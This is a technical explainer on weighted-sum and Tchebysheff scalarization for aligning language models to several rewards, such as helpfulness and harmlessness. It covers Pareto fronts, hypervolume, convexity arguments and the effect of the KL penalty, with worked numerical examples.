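# Weighted-Sum and Tchebysheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Preference Alignment

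## What is being traded off when a language model is aligned to several rewards?

Multi-objective preference alignment is the training of a language model toward several measures of quality at once, for instance how helpful its answers are and how harmless. The measures often conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A training algorithm needs that decision in the form of a single number to push upward, and the name for a rule that turns several quantities into one number is *scalarization*. Most developers use the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization: multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add the results. Tchebysheff scalarization, which researchers in optimisation have studied since the 1970s, instead minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. (Other spellings are Tchebycheff and Chebyshev.)

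The weighted sum provably misses some of the best available trade-offs between rewards. In *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026) note that earlier alignment work has largely relied on it, and they replace it with a smoothed Tchebysheff rule. Their examples of conflicting rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness in a chatbot, and catalytic activity and specificity in an engineered protein.

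### Training on a single reward

A language model is a *policy* $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *reward* $r(x, y)$ is a numerical score for the response, where higher is better.

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers learn the reward from comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form a *preference pair*. A *reward model* is a second network, usually a language model with an added output that produces a single score. Developers fit it so that preferred responses score above rejected ones. They normally use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$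 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the labeller is equally likely to pick either response. With a gap of 1, the labeller picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%.

The next step is to adjust the policy so that its responses earn more reward. Chasing reward alone tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only an approximation and some bad responses score well on it. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before this stage of training. In the form that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give, it is equivalent to

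$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. Take a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. It adds $\log 10$, about 2.3, to that average whenever it comes up, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, this costs 0.23 units of reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy travel further. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model's output varied, and it limits the over-optimisation that degrades quality.

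Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits the reward model, then maximises this objective by running reinforcement learning against that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum, but it trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

With several rewards, each policy has a list of expected values, $(\mathbb{E}[r_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[r_m])$, one for each objective. The formula above doesn't define how to compare two such lists, though this would hardly matter if the rewards rose and fell together.

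### How far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured this conflict inside reward models. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, and trained three kinds of reward model from the same starting networks: one on each part, and one on both. A comparison counts as correct when the reward model scores the better response higher, so random guessing is right about half the time. The conflict is clearest on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, which mixes prompts a model should refuse with prompts it should answer.

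| Training data of the reward model | Correct where refusal is right | Correct where an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

On prompts that conflict with its training, each specialised model scores far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it has learned a preference that is wrong for those prompts. A model trained on both kinds of data scores in between, about 13 points below the harmlessness model where refusal is right and 27 points below the helpfulness model where an answer is right.

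Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. About half of the neurons they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were common to both, compared with 30% for a random selection. The jointly trained model lost 10 points on harmlessness tasks when they switched off the shared neurons, but only 1.2 when they switched off the neurons specific to harmlessness. They also copied the shared neurons' activations into the joint model from each of the two specialised models. Activations from one tended to raise its accuracy on harmlessness tasks, while activations from the other tended to lower it. This effect was close to zero on helpfulness tasks, so the evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons comes mainly from harmlessness tasks.

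The opposition isn't uniform across prompts either. The harmlessness-trained models did better on comparisons where the worse response is superficially appealing, in one variant by 74% to 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova read this as robustness to misleading answers. But these models may simply score eager-looking answers low in general, which would also explain why they got only 18% right on an easy set of ordinary helpfulness comparisons. All the networks came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are small by current standards.

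Reward models only measure behavior, and what matters is how the trained policy behaves. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model works with simulated software tools. A second language model scores each run from 0 to 3 on safety and, separately, on helpfulness. In one task, the user asks to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After it, the model asked the user what the dose should be, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

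Plaut applied DPO to four open models, choosing the preference pairs by safety, by helpfulness, or by the average of the two scores. Across all the configurations, gains in one score came with losses in the other, and the results lay close to a single downward-sloping line ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on the average, in effect a weighted sum with equal weights, gave another point on that line.

Plaut's data suggest that scores beyond the line are possible. An agent that first uses its tools to find out what is safe and then acts will typically score 3 on both safety and helpfulness. GPT-5.1, one of the models whose runs went into the training data, averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety under one of the two evaluators. Across the training data, the two scores had almost no correlation ($R^2 = 0.01$). So the line marks where this particular training stopped. Plaut leaves the reason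 open. It could be a general weakness of DPO, a real interaction between safety and helpfulness, or a lack of data, since the averaged score yielded far fewer usable pairs than either score alone. Any curve drawn through the results of a few trained models and labelled a Pareto front may likewise fall short of what is possible.

Other pairs of rewards behave similarly. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan et al., 2025) describes the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on its chat benchmark as anti-correlated. It reports a second such pair in summarisation, where a reward for factual consistency favours short summaries and a reward for overall quality favours comprehensive ones. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) studies the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity, because training for helpfulness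 tends to produce long answers and many users want short ones. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training reasoning models for safety lowered their accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Optimisation theory has a vocabulary for comparing lists of numbers without first deciding how much each entry is worth. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, state the definitions for costs; for rewards the inequalities turn round. The *attainable set* contains every vector of objective values that some available choice achieves. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ in it:

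- $u$ *dominates* $v$ if $u_i \ge v_i$ on every objective and $u_i > v_i$ on at least one.
- $u$ *strictly dominates* $v$ if $u_i > v_i$ on every objective.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no attainable outcome dominates it, so improving one objective means worsening another. It is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no attainable outcome strictly dominates it, which is a weaker condition. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective vectors of the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

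A small invented example makes these concrete. Someone asks a model how to open the lock on a front door, and the model has three responses available. Response A gives full instructions, B is a flat refusal, and C offers a few general remarks about locks and suggests a locksmith. Two reward models score them, helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (0, 1), \qquad C = (0.4, 0.4).$$

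Response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. In every pair, each response is better on one reward and worse on the other, so none dominates another. If the policy must choose a single response, all three are therefore Pareto-optimal and make up the whole Pareto front. A policy that picks among them at random can also achieve average scores between these points.

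Suppose we add a response D, which is A with a step missing and has rewards (0.7, 0). A dominates D because it is more helpful and equally harmless, so D is not Pareto-optimal. But no response is better than D on both rewards, because A only ties with it on harmlessness, and B and C are less helpful. D is therefore weakly Pareto-optimal, even though there is no reason to choose it when A is available.

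Pareto-optimality rules out any option that another beats on one reward and at least matches on the other, but it doesn't favor C over A or B. That choice depends on the developer's priorities. For example, if a developer requires at least 0.3 on both rewards, only C qualifies.

### Measuring a set of outcomes by hypervolume

Researchers who compare alignment methods usually have a set of trained models for each method, one for each setting of the priorities, and want a single score for the set. A common choice is the *hypervolume*, which is measured from a reference point worse than every outcome of interest. When higher values are better, each outcome defines a box with the reference point as its lower corner and the outcome as its upper corner (*Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, 2014). The hypervolume is the size of the region the boxes cover together, with overlaps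 counted once. With two objectives, it is an area.

With the reference point at (0, 0), A's box is 1 wide and 0 high, so its area is zero, as is B's. C's box is 0.4 by 0.4, with an area of 0.16. If the reference point moves to (−0.1, −0.1), A's box becomes 1.1 by 0.1, with an area of 0.11. B's box has the same area, and the two overlap in a square of area 0.01, so together they cover 0.21. C again adds 0.16 that neither A nor B covers, for a total of 0.37. The table adds a third reference point, much further away, and a column for C alone.

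| Reference point | A and B | A, B and C | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| (−1, −1) | 3.00 | 3.16 | 1.96 |

C contributes 0.16 in every row, which is the entire total in the top row, 43% of it in the middle row and 5% in the bottom row. The ranking also changes. With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), the compromise C alone covers more than the two extremes together, but at (−1, −1) it covers much less. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives the general rule that a distant reference point favours extreme outcomes, while a close one gives more weight to those in the middle.

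Hypervolume remains popular because a set of outcomes that dominates another always gets the higher score. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) note in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that, of the known measures of this sort, only those built on hypervolume have this property, called strict monotonicity. The reference point is a matter of convention, but Tang, Liang and Li (2026) warn in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* that results can be highly sensitive to it, and that an outcome outside the region it bounds contributes nothing. They set it by taking the worst value on each objective within a set of undominated outcomes and subtracting a tenth of the range. For A, B and C, this gives exactly (−0.1, −0.1).

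Percentage gains in hypervolume are especially hard to interpret without knowing the reference point. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18.5% improvement in hypervolume on a safety-alignment task. In the three-response example, adding C to A and B increases hypervolume by 76% when the reference point is (−0.1, −0.1), but by 5% when it is (−1, −1).

### Why developers add the rewards up

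Hypervolume grades a set of models after training. The training itself still needs one number, and the weighted sum supplies it with very little trouble. Choose weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that are not negative and add up to 1, and put the combined reward where the single reward used to be:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[w_1 r_1(x, y) + \dots + w_m r_m(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

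The training code can use the weighted sum like any other reward. Zhou and colleagues say that most multi-objective versions of RLHF add the rewards for this reason, since the standard pipeline then works unchanged. Wang and colleagues call the approach tractable and controllable, and argue that varying the weights covers a significant area of the Pareto front.

The weighted sum also takes little computation to optimise. Adaptive gradient methods, one family of alternatives, search at each training step for a direction that improves all the objectives together. Lin and colleagues explain that this typically requires computing a separate gradient for each objective and then solving a small optimisation problem. For a large network, this adds a lot of computation. They also cite several studies of deep networks that learn many tasks at once, in which a well-tuned weighted sum, or even one with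 random weights, was competitive with many of these methods.

Offering more than one trade-off takes more compute, because the basic method needs a separate training run for each set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Gupta and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by putting the weights in the prompt, so that a single model learns to respond to all of them. Their method still ranks responses by a weighted sum, so at least one of A and B scores above C whatever the weights are.

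## Why can a weighted sum not reach some Pareto-optimal outcomes?

Take the three responses to the question about the front-door lock, and put a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1 - w$ on harmlessness. Response A, the full instructions, scores $w$. Response B, the refusal, scores $1 - w$. Response C, the general remarks about locks, scores

$$0.4w + 0.4(1 - w) = 0.4.$$

The two weights add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and the better of A and B scores at least 0.5. C scores at least 0.1 less than the better of A and B under every pair of weights. A developer who wants C can't get it by tuning the weights, even though C is Pareto-optimal when the policy has to choose a single response.

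A weighted sum can select C only if C does at least as well as the point halfway between A and B, which is (0.5, 0.5). If C scored 0.49 on both rewards, no weights would select it. At 0.51 it would win, but only for values of $w$ between 0.49 and 0.51, and at 0.6 it would win for values between 0.4 and 0.6.

### The supporting line

All outcomes with the same weighted sum $s$ lie on the straight line $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = s$, which has slope $-w_1/w_2$. Raising $s$ moves the line outward without changing its slope. Maximising the weighted sum means moving the line as far outward as possible while it still touches the attainable set. The maximiser is a point where the line touches the set in this final position, and the whole set lies on the line or behind it. This line is a *supporting line*. With three objectives it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.

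Some Pareto-optimal points have no such line. Suppose an average of several attainable outcomes beats an outcome $p$ on every objective. The weights are non-negative and at least one is positive, so the average has a higher weighted sum than $p$ whatever the weights. The weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums, which can't exceed the largest of them. So at least one of the outcomes in the average has a higher weighted sum than $p$, and $p$ is not the maximiser. In the lock example, $p$ is C and the average is (0.5, 0.5).

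The *convex hull* of the attainable set contains all weighted averages of its points. A point strictly inside the hull can be improved slightly on every objective without leaving the hull, so no weighted sum has its maximum there. The non-convex parts of the front lie inside the hull in this way. In optimisation, a Pareto-optimal point that no weighted sum can select is usually called *unsupported*. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes supported points as lying on the hull's boundary, which has to mean the outer boundary. If A, B and C are the only responses, C is a corner of the hull, but it is on the side facing the origin, where a supporting line would need negative weights. Adding a response that scores zero on both rewards puts C strictly inside the hull.

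Trying more weights doesn't help, since the argument applies to all of them. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reports this limitation in engineering design, where material is laid out to make a structure both light and stiff. How well the weighted sum approximated the front depended strongly on the front's shape, and sampling more weights could not remove the limitation. *Algorithms and Differential Game Representations for Exploring Nonconvex Pareto Fronts* (2026) uses weighted sums to compute the hull's boundary. In its test problem, an exhaustive search over a grid of 150 by 150 points gave the true front, and parts of that front lay strictly off the boundary.

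The topology paper also explains how such fronts arise. Designs fall into families, each with its own front, and the overall front consists of pieces from several of them. The overall front can have a dent where it switches from one family to another, even if no family's own front has one.

### A continuous front that bends inward

With only three responses, it might look as if C is missing because there are too few options nearby. A continuous front removes that possibility. Let the attainable set be the region between the two axes and the curve

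$$r_2 = (1 - \sqrt{r_1})^2, \qquad 0 \le r_1 \le 1,$$

which runs from (0, 1) down to (1, 0) and sags toward the origin, passing through (0.25, 0.25) on the way. The curve falls all the way along, so every point on it is Pareto-optimal. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{dr_2}{dr_1} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{r_1}}, \qquad \frac{d^2 r_2}{dr_1^2} = \frac{1}{2\, r_1^{3/2}} > 0.$$

Now write the weighted sum as a function of position along the front, with weight $w$ on $r_1$:

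$$S(r_1) = w r_1 + (1 - w)(1 - \sqrt{r_1})^2.$$

The term $w r_1$ is linear and contributes nothing to the second derivative. So $S'' = (1-w)/(2 r_1^{3/2})$, which is positive for every $w$ below 1. A function that curves upward everywhere has its maximum at one end of its range, here (0, 1) or (1, 0). (At $w = 1$ the sum is just $r_1$, with its maximum at (1, 0).)

The slope $S' = 1 - (1-w)/\sqrt{r_1}$ is zero at a point in between, where $r_1 = (1-w)^2$, $r_2 = w^2$, and the weighted sum equals $w(1-w)$. Because $S$ curves upward, this point is the minimum of $S$.

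| Weight on $r_1$ | Point with zero slope | Weighted sum there | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.49, 0.09) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | (0.09, 0.49) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Every point between the two ends of the front has exactly one weight that makes the slope of the weighted sum zero there, and for that weight the point has the lowest weighted sum on the front. An optimiser that takes gradient steps along the front therefore moves away from it. If a developer wants (0.25, 0.25) and uses equal weights, which give a zero slope there, an optimiser that starts at $r_1 = 0.3$ ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at $r_1 = 0.2$ ends at (0, 1). The starting point can even override the weights. With a weight of 0.7 on $r_1$, an optimiser that starts at $r_1 = 0.05$ still ends at (0, 1), where the weighted sum is 0.30, although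 it is 0.70 at (1, 0).

A straight level curve can be tangent to a non-convex part of the Pareto front without supporting the attainable set. For example, the line $r_1 + r_2 = 0.5$ is tangent to this front at (0.25, 0.25), but the rest of the front lies beyond the line. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) therefore gives a common but slightly inaccurate explanation of the failure when it says that straight level curves "cannot be tangent to non-convex parts of the Pareto front".

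Much of the literature minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which reverses the curvature that causes trouble. Weighted sums work well on a cost front that curves toward the origin but struggle with one that bulges away from it. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses the cost front $c_2 = 1 - 0.5c_1 - 0.5c_1^2$ as a hard test. Its second derivative is −1, and weighted sums miss every point between its two ends. At $c_1 = 0.5$, for instance, the average cost is 0.5625, compared with 0.5 at either end. To avoid confusion, "convex" is best kept for the attainable set, since a convex set of rewards has a concave outer edge.

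### When the weighted sum does reach everything

If the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. For a Pareto-optimal outcome $p$, the region of all points that beat it on every objective, attainable or not, is convex. It contains no attainable point, because $p$ is Pareto-optimal. A hyperplane can separate any two convex sets that don't overlap, so one separates this region from the attainable set. It must pass through $p$, which belongs to the attainable set and sits at the corner of the region. The weights are the coefficients of this hyperplane. None can be negative, because the region extends without limit along each objective, and a negative weight would put some of its points on the same side as the attainable set.

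*Proof of fungibility theorem*, an appendix to an online essay, states the same result for any collection of functions whose attainable values form a convex set. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) notes that the direction pointing straight out of a convex set at a boundary point defines a supporting hyperplane there. Where the boundary is smooth, that direction gives the weights.

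A front that bulges outward makes a good comparison with the earlier one. Let the attainable set be the region between the axes and $r_2 = 1 - r_1^2$. The weighted sum along the front is $S = w r_1 + (1-w)(1 - r_1^2)$, and its second derivative, $-2(1-w)$, is now negative. The point where the slope is zero is therefore the maximum. It lies at

$$r_1 = \frac{w}{2(1-w)}$$

until $w$ reaches 2/3, and at $r_1 = 1$ for all larger weights. Equal weights select (0.5, 0.75), with a weighted sum of 0.625, while both ends score 0.5.

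Non-negative weights can be zero, which allows a response to tie with one that dominates it. If all the weight goes to helpfulness in the lock example, response A scores 1, but so does a response with the same instructions plus advice on not being seen. A dominates that response because it is equally helpful and less harmful. Strictly positive weights prevent such ties, but on some fronts they also miss a few Pareto-optimal points.

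Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, worked out exactly which points those are. He called an outcome *properly efficient* if it is Pareto-optimal and there is a number $M$ such that any alternative with a gain on one objective has a loss of at least $1/M$ times that gain on some other objective. This limits how favourable a trade away from the outcome can be.

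On the front $r_2 = 1 - r_1^2$, the endpoint (0, 1) fails this test. Giving up 0.01 of $r_2$ there gains 0.1 of $r_1$, a rate of 10 to 1. Giving up 0.0001 gains 0.01, a rate of 100 to 1. The rate grows without limit as the sacrifice shrinks, so hardly anyone would insist on staying at such a point.

Geoffrion proved two theorems about these outcomes. The first is that any outcome that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient, whatever the shape of the front. Positive weights therefore never lead to a dominated outcome, provided the optimiser finds the true maximum. The proof also gives a value for $M$, the limit on the exchange rate between objectives. With two objectives weighted 0.9 and 0.1, $M$ is 9, since any exchange better than 9 to 1 would have raised the weighted sum. The second theorem is the converse, that every properly efficient outcome maximises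 some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. It requires the feasible choices to form a convex set and every objective to be a concave function on that set.

Little is lost by leaving out the outcomes that positive weights miss, because under mild further conditions they are limits of outcomes that positive weights reach. Geoffrion showed this using an earlier result by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. In the example, a weight of 0.01 on $r_1$ gives about (0.005, 0.99997), and smaller positive weights come arbitrarily close to (0, 1).

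Lin and colleagues cite Geoffrion's paper for the weighted sum, but the method is older, and *ParetoChat* credits it to Zadeh in 1963. Geoffrion established conditions under which the method is complete. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) called its failure outside those conditions "well-known". They gave a geometrical argument for the failure, and later papers often cite them for the result.

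### Ties on flat stretches

The converse guarantees that each outcome on a convex front maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, but other outcomes may maximise it for the same weights. The straight front $r_2 = 1 - r_1$ is the extreme case. With equal weights, every point scores 0.5, so every point is a maximiser. With any other weights, the only maximiser is one of the two endpoints. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through the same front for costs.

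Policies that answer the lock question with A some of the time and B the rest have exactly this front. If a policy gives A with probability $p$, its expected rewards are $(p, 1-p)$. Suppose a developer wants A 70% of the time. A weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes always answering A optimal, and a weight of 0.49 makes always answering B optimal. At 0.5, every mixture maximises the weighted sum, so the result depends on where training started and on noise during training. The developer therefore can't use the weights to select a particular mixture, such as the one with 70% A.

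Random mixing also means that C is no longer Pareto-optimal, because an even mixture of A and B has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and dominates it. Language models sample their responses at random, so their fronts may not have the non-convex parts where a weighted sum would miss outcomes.

### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

Das and Dennis examined a second fault, which affects convex fronts too. Developers usually space the weights evenly to get an even spread of trade-offs, but the outcomes can still be uneven. Das and Dennis traced this to the relation between the weights and the slope of the front. On a smooth front that bulges outward, the weighted sum is maximised at the point where the slope equals $-w_1/w_2$. Where the front is nearly straight, the slope hardly changes over a long stretch, so a small change in the weights moves the outcome across all of it. Where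 the front bends sharply, a wide range of weights leads to almost the same outcome.

The front $r_2 = 1 - r_1^2$ has no dent and no flat stretch, but eleven evenly spaced weights cover it badly:

| Weight on $r_1$ | Outcome | Distance from the previous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | – |
| 0.1 | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | (0.13, 0.98) | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | (0.21, 0.95) | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | (0.33, 0.89) | 0.14 |
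| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | (0.75, 0.44) | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.9 and 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The first five outcomes lie in a quarter of the front. The last four are identical, so if each weight requires a separate training run, three of those runs are wasted. Only two outcomes fall inside the remaining three quarters of the front, where most of the real compromises are.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, turn this analysis into a correction for the case of two objectives. They treat the weight as a dial that moves the outcome along the front, and define the *traversal speed* $v(w)$ as the distance the outcome moves per unit change in the weight. Adding up the speed from 0 to $w$ gives the length of front covered so far. Dividing by the total length gives a function $\Phi(w)$ that rises from 0 to 1, the fraction of the front covered by the time the dial reaches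 $w$. For $N + 1$ evenly spaced outcomes, the weights should be

$$w_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n}{N}\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

On the example front, five evenly spaced outcomes need weights of about 0, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67. Four of the five fall between 0.4 and 0.7. A developer with a definite preference can use the same function to ask for a position on the front, say three quarters of the way along, and look up the weight that leads there. (Strictly, Jiang and colleagues assume that the speed never falls to zero, which excludes weights above 2/3 in this example, where the dial turns and nothing moves.)

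In a real training problem, $\Phi$ isn't known in advance, so SURF estimates it in rounds. It solves the problem at a first set of weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, builds an approximate $\Phi$ from them, and uses that to choose the next set of weights. Each solve starts from an earlier solution to save computation. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the error in $\Phi$ shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of outcomes. In experiments on bandit problems, simulated control tasks and language-model alignment, they report more uniform coverage than the baselines with the same training budget.

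SURF measures distance in units of reward, so "evenly spaced" depends on how each reward is scaled. Multiplying one reward by ten makes the corrected weights spread the outcomes mostly along that reward. SURF also doesn't change the scalarization, so when used with a weighted sum, it can redistribute outcomes among those the weighted sum can reach, but it can't reach any others.

A gap in the front left by a set of trained models may therefore have either cause, and each needs a different remedy. Trying weights between those on either side of the gap can help distinguish the causes. On the front in the table, a weight of 0.65 gives (0.93, 0.14), which falls between the outcomes for 0.6 and 0.7. Across a dent or a straight stretch, the result keeps jumping from one side to the other, no matter how closely the weights are spaced.

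Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, report a gap whose cause is similarly ambiguous. They searched for prompts that make a language model accurate on a task while using few tokens, and found that using a fixed weighted sum tended to confine the search to a narrow region of the front. They call this "scalarization collapse" and cite Das and Dennis in support. Prompts are discrete, so unsupported points are quite possible. But their weighted-sum search also kept the four highest-scoring prompts in each round, and prompts that rank highest under one set of weights will tend to resemble each other whatever the front's shape. They tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on accuracy, too coarse a grid to distinguish a dent from uneven spacing.

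## Does a language model's Pareto front have non-convex parts?

Researchers who propose alternatives to the weighted sum often start from its failure on non-convex fronts. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that linear scalarization "cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto frontier", and argue that hard cases need vector-valued objectives instead. The mathematics is right, but it matters for language models only if their fronts have such regions. They support the claim with a citation. Their own experiment tests whether four models notice conflicts, disagreements and missing information when given 91 difficult prompts, and does not measure the shape of a front.

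They also object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a severe failure on another. This is a good reason to put hard limits on some rewards, but it happens on convex fronts too, so it isn't evidence that the front has non-convex parts.

### Random choice makes the attainable set convex

The main objection to the claim is that a language model chooses its responses at random. For a given prompt $x$, the expected value of reward $i$ is

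$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x, y),$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a developer has two policies and uses one with probability $t$ and the other with probability $1-t$. The expected value of every reward is then $t$ times its value under one policy plus $1-t$ times its value under the other. So if two reward vectors are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is attainable too, which is what it means for a set to be convex. By the hyperplane argument, every Pareto-optimal vector then maximises some weighted sum. In the lock example, the even mixture of A and B dominates C, so the weighted sum misses nothing by skipping C.

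A single policy can reproduce the coin toss exactly, even though a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it averages the two models' next-token probabilities, weighting each model by how likely it was to write the text so far, which is always available to a language model. Suppose one model opens with "Sure" and gives instructions, while the other opens with "Sorry" and refuses. After "Sure", all the weight goes to the model that gives instructions. If the weights stayed fixed instead, the policy could open with "Sure" and then drift into a refusal.

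In reinforcement learning in general, several routes can lead to the same state, so a policy based only on the current state has no information about which of two policies to follow. Many researchers therefore believed that attainable sets in this setting were non-convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the sets are convex if there are finitely many states and actions. The main step in their proof is that a small change to a policy can move its expected returns in any direction, unless the policy is already optimal for some set of weights, which may include negative ones. This implies that the attainable set is convex, so weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal outcome.

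Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sharpened this for tasks of fixed length in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showing that the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Strictly positive weights can miss Pareto-optimal points on some curved fronts, but not on a polytope, where the rate at which one objective trades for another is bounded. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

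### What the KL penalty adds

Flat faces still cause ties. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope, and that the few exceptions also lead to a corner if the weights are off by a tiny amount.

Alignment training normally includes a KL penalty, though, and the penalty bends the faces outward. For one prompt, the penalised version of objective $i$ is

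$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x, y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is linear in the probabilities, so its second derivatives are zero. The penalty term's second derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ is $-\beta/\pi(y \mid x)$, which is negative, and its mixed derivatives are zero. $J_i$ is therefore strictly concave, so a mixture of two different policies scores higher on every objective than the average of their scores with the same weights.

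For example, suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that always answers A has a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 2$, about 0.07, so its penalised scores are (0.93, −0.07). Always answering B gives (−0.07, 0.93). The point halfway between these is (0.43, 0.43), but the even mixture of the two policies is the reference model, so it has no penalty and scores (0.5, 0.5).

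Because of this concavity, the attainable vectors together with everything they dominate form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal vector of penalised objectives therefore maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The weights add up to 1, so this sum is the usual training objective: the weighted sum of the rewards minus a single KL penalty.

Plain concavity would be enough for that result. Strict concavity also guarantees that each set of weights has only one best policy, which is

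$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(x, y) + \dots + w_m r_m(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy changes smoothly as the weights change. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness in the two-response example, the probability of A is $\sigma((2w - 1)/\beta)$. A developer who wants A 70% of the time can use a weight of about 0.542 when $\beta = 0.1$. Without the penalty, no weight makes that mixture the unique optimum. The policy becomes more sensitive to the weight as the penalty shrinks. Moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the probability of A from 50% to 55% when $\beta = 0.1$, but to 88% when $\beta = 0.01$.

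Lu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They added a strongly concave term to every objective and showed that each set of positive weights then selects one Pareto-optimal point, that every such point has weights that select it, and that the point moves continuously with the weights. The term they used in practice was entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The KL penalty is closely related, since

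$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

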